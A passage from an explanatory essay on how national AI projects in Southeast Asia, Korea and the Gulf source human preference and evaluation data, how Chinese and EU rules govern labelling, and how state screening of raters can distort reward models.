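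The source of the training signal has changed from version to version. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tuned version 3 on a dataset called SEA-Preference. They do not say who made the comparisons, how many raters took part or where they lived, and refer readers to an online model card for details. Tuning the Llama-based version raised its score for Indonesian conversation from 56 to 68 but lowered its average across the main regional tests from 58 to 51. The developers recovered the loss by merging the tuned model with others, which also weakened whatever effect the preference data had.

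For version 4, released in late 2025, the team made preference pairs without asking anyone to choose between replies. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* explains that the team took a good reply from a training conversation and deliberately made it worse. The original automatically became the preferred reply. This method can teach a model to avoid a rude or muddled condolence message, but it can't show whether Indonesians would prefer a spiritual message to a secular one, because one reply in each pair is just a worse version of the other. Native speakers helped assess the finished model, but Google DeepMind does not say how many or how the team chose them.

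*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how the latest version learns from a much larger Nvidia model. SEA-LION writes a reply, and training moves it towards the words the Nvidia model would have been likely to choose at each step. This process needs no preference labels, but the Nvidia model has already learned preferences during its own training, and these can pass to SEA-LION.

The larger of the two new models scored 63.4 on the regional test, compared with 49.3 for the Nvidia model it started from, and its Tamil score rose from 22 to 56. Native speakers helped build the test, so people from the region had a say in what it measures. One part, designed with Filipinos for an earlier dataset, asks for a culturally appropriate response to a situation Filipinos might encounter. An AI judge now grades those answers using criteria written for each prompt. The scores are useful evidence of competence,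 but users in Manila might still prefer another model.

### Surveys and tests in Korea and the Arab world

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *KorNAT*, came closer to measuring national opinion. They asked 6,174 Korean adults how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 4,000 statements on social issues, and each statement received about 219 usable responses. The participants gave their own views, but they were rating statements about society rather than chatbot replies, so their answers are not preference labels.

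To find topics that mattered to Koreans, the researchers collected 1,644 keywords from news articles, reports on social conflict and an earlier study of bias. An OpenAI model drafted statements from recent news and 34 Korean graduates revised them, so AI influenced what Koreans were asked. Koreans supplied the answers, and the researchers removed participants who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently.

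The online sample was not representative. People aged 60 or over make up about 20% of Korea's population but only 11% of respondents. The researchers corrected for this by weighting answers by age and gender, education, region and income. They calculated most of these weights separately and multiplied them together, which can overcorrect. An older person might have an age weight of 1.74. If people with little schooling had a weight of 2, an older person with little schooling would count nearly 3.5 times. Many Koreans with little schooling are also old, so the age weight already makes up part of the shortage of people with little schooling. Calculating the weights jointly would avoid correcting for the same gap twice.

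Koreans were divided in their answers. A model's score on each question was the share of people who had chosen the same answer, so even a model that always picked the most popular of the five options would average only 0.45. This scoring favours a model that always gives the majority's answer, but Lee and colleagues also published the full distribution of opinion, which a developer could use to check whether a model represents the minority as well.

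The Telecommunications Technology Association, a government-affiliated body, reviewed the dataset's quality and approved it. The survey dates from 2023, and the researchers tested seven models from that period. Only two reached the reference score for social values. Those scores no longer describe current models, but the method is still useful because a developer could ask the same people about pairs of replies and compare their answers with an AI judge's choices.

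Gulf governments have sponsored models for Arabic, a language that many countries share. Researchers at Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority developed ALLaM. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) write in *ALLaM* that "extensive alignment with human preferences" helped the model outperform larger models with lower-quality alignment. That claim is about performance, and Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans could each still ask whose preferences the model learned.

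A research institute in Doha built Fanar with sponsorship from Qatar's communications ministry. *Fanar* (2025) describes a separate system for religious questions that retrieves relevant texts before the model answers, and *Fanar 2.0* (2026) keeps a component for Islamic content. Retrieval can make an answer easier to check, because a reader can look up the source text. It also moves part of the judgement from raters to whoever selects the texts, and Muslims from different schools of law might select different ones.

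Native speakers have tested both models. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) gave 1,623 Arabic prompts to Fanar 2.0, ALLaM, an earlier Jais model and three general-purpose models. Three native speakers, typically from different regions, rated each reply's cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5 and gave reasons for their ratings. Each rater spent about 25 minutes on a set of six replies, and the work took roughly 2,000 hours in all.

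These raters judged finished models and did not supply training labels. Their instructions defined an inappropriate reply as one that violated widely recognised community norms, so they were not simply rating what they liked. Using raters from different regions makes it less likely that one country's customs will be mistaken for those of all Arabs. But the target was a general Arabic-speaking audience, and three raters per reply are too few to show whether Qataris and Saudis differ. The test did not cover Qatar's many residents who speak little Arabic.

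### What Chinese and European law require

China regulates the work of raters directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023 and cover services for the public in mainland China. If a provider uses human labelling during development, it must write clear and workable labelling rules, check samples of the labels for accuracy and train the labellers.

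The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the details in a technical document in February 2024. Providers should test raters before they start work, retrain and retest them regularly, and suspend or disqualify them when necessary. The test covers the labelling rules, the tools, data security and the ability to recognise safety risks. Nobody should do both labelling and reviewing on the same task, and at least one reviewer should approve every label that concerns safety. Providers should also give raters enough time, a protection that the Indian annotators with constantly rising targets lacked. The document is not itself a law, but providers have used it to assess their services before registering them with the authorities. A national standard on the security of data labelling, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025.

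Separating the two duties prevents raters from approving their own mistakes. This works well when a label has a correct answer, such as whether a reply reveals somebody's address, but less well for personal preferences, because a reviewer may overrule an honest opinion. The requirements cover competence and procedure, so a provider can meet them without recruiting a cross-section of the population.

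The European Union's AI Act regulates the data but leaves the choice of raters to the developer. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. The article also lists labelling among the steps developers must manage properly.

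A version of a general chatbot that ranked job applicants or helped officials examine residence permit applications would normally be high-risk. A government commission alone does not make a general chatbot high-risk. If a developer tuned the hiring version on labels from Parisians and sold it to an employer in Romania, the developer might have to show that those labels suited Romanian applicants. The Act does not require Romanian raters, so other evidence could be enough.

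These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and migration, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### When the state chooses the raters

A government has some advantages over a company in choosing raters. It can pay for work in languages that offer little profit, and reach people through schools, libraries and local offices. Its officials may know which regions and religious communities a foreign contractor has missed. In a democracy, voters can also remove the ministers responsible. Swiss voters have no say over how Alibaba trains the model that judged Apertus's replies.

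The same power can exclude dissent. The risks that Chinese raters learn to recognise include discrimination and breaches of privacy, which people in many countries would want a model to avoid, but also inciting subversion of state power and harming national unity. A rater who prefers a reply that criticises officials could fail the test for not recognising a risk. The provider may regard this as enforcing the law, but the resulting labels can't show how many citizens agree with the excluded rater.

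Removing those raters affects the reward model as well as the sample. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants prefer a reply that avoids criticism and 30 prefer one that includes it. With everyone in the pool, the reward gap is 0.85. If the test removes all 30, the labels are unanimous, and no finite gap is best under the Bradley-Terry formula because a larger one always fits better. Only limits built into training stop the gap from growing. The model then predicts with near-certainty that people prefer the reply without criticism, although 30 of the applicants preferred the other.

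Companies also screen out people who disagree, as OpenAI did with its early contractors, and few outsiders could have challenged its researchers' answers. But a view that one company rejects may still appear in a competitor's model. A state requirement that covers every public service in a country leaves fewer alternatives, so its mistakes and exclusions affect more people.

A state can be involved without choosing people for their opinions. The French government runs a voting site without knowing who the voters are, so it can't remove its critics, but it also can't correct for the surplus of AI enthusiasts. In Korea, researchers chose the questions and surveyed the public, and the government-affiliated body reviewed the quality of the result. The researchers' keywords deliberately covered conflicts over gender, age and wealth, and the published data include how many people took each side.
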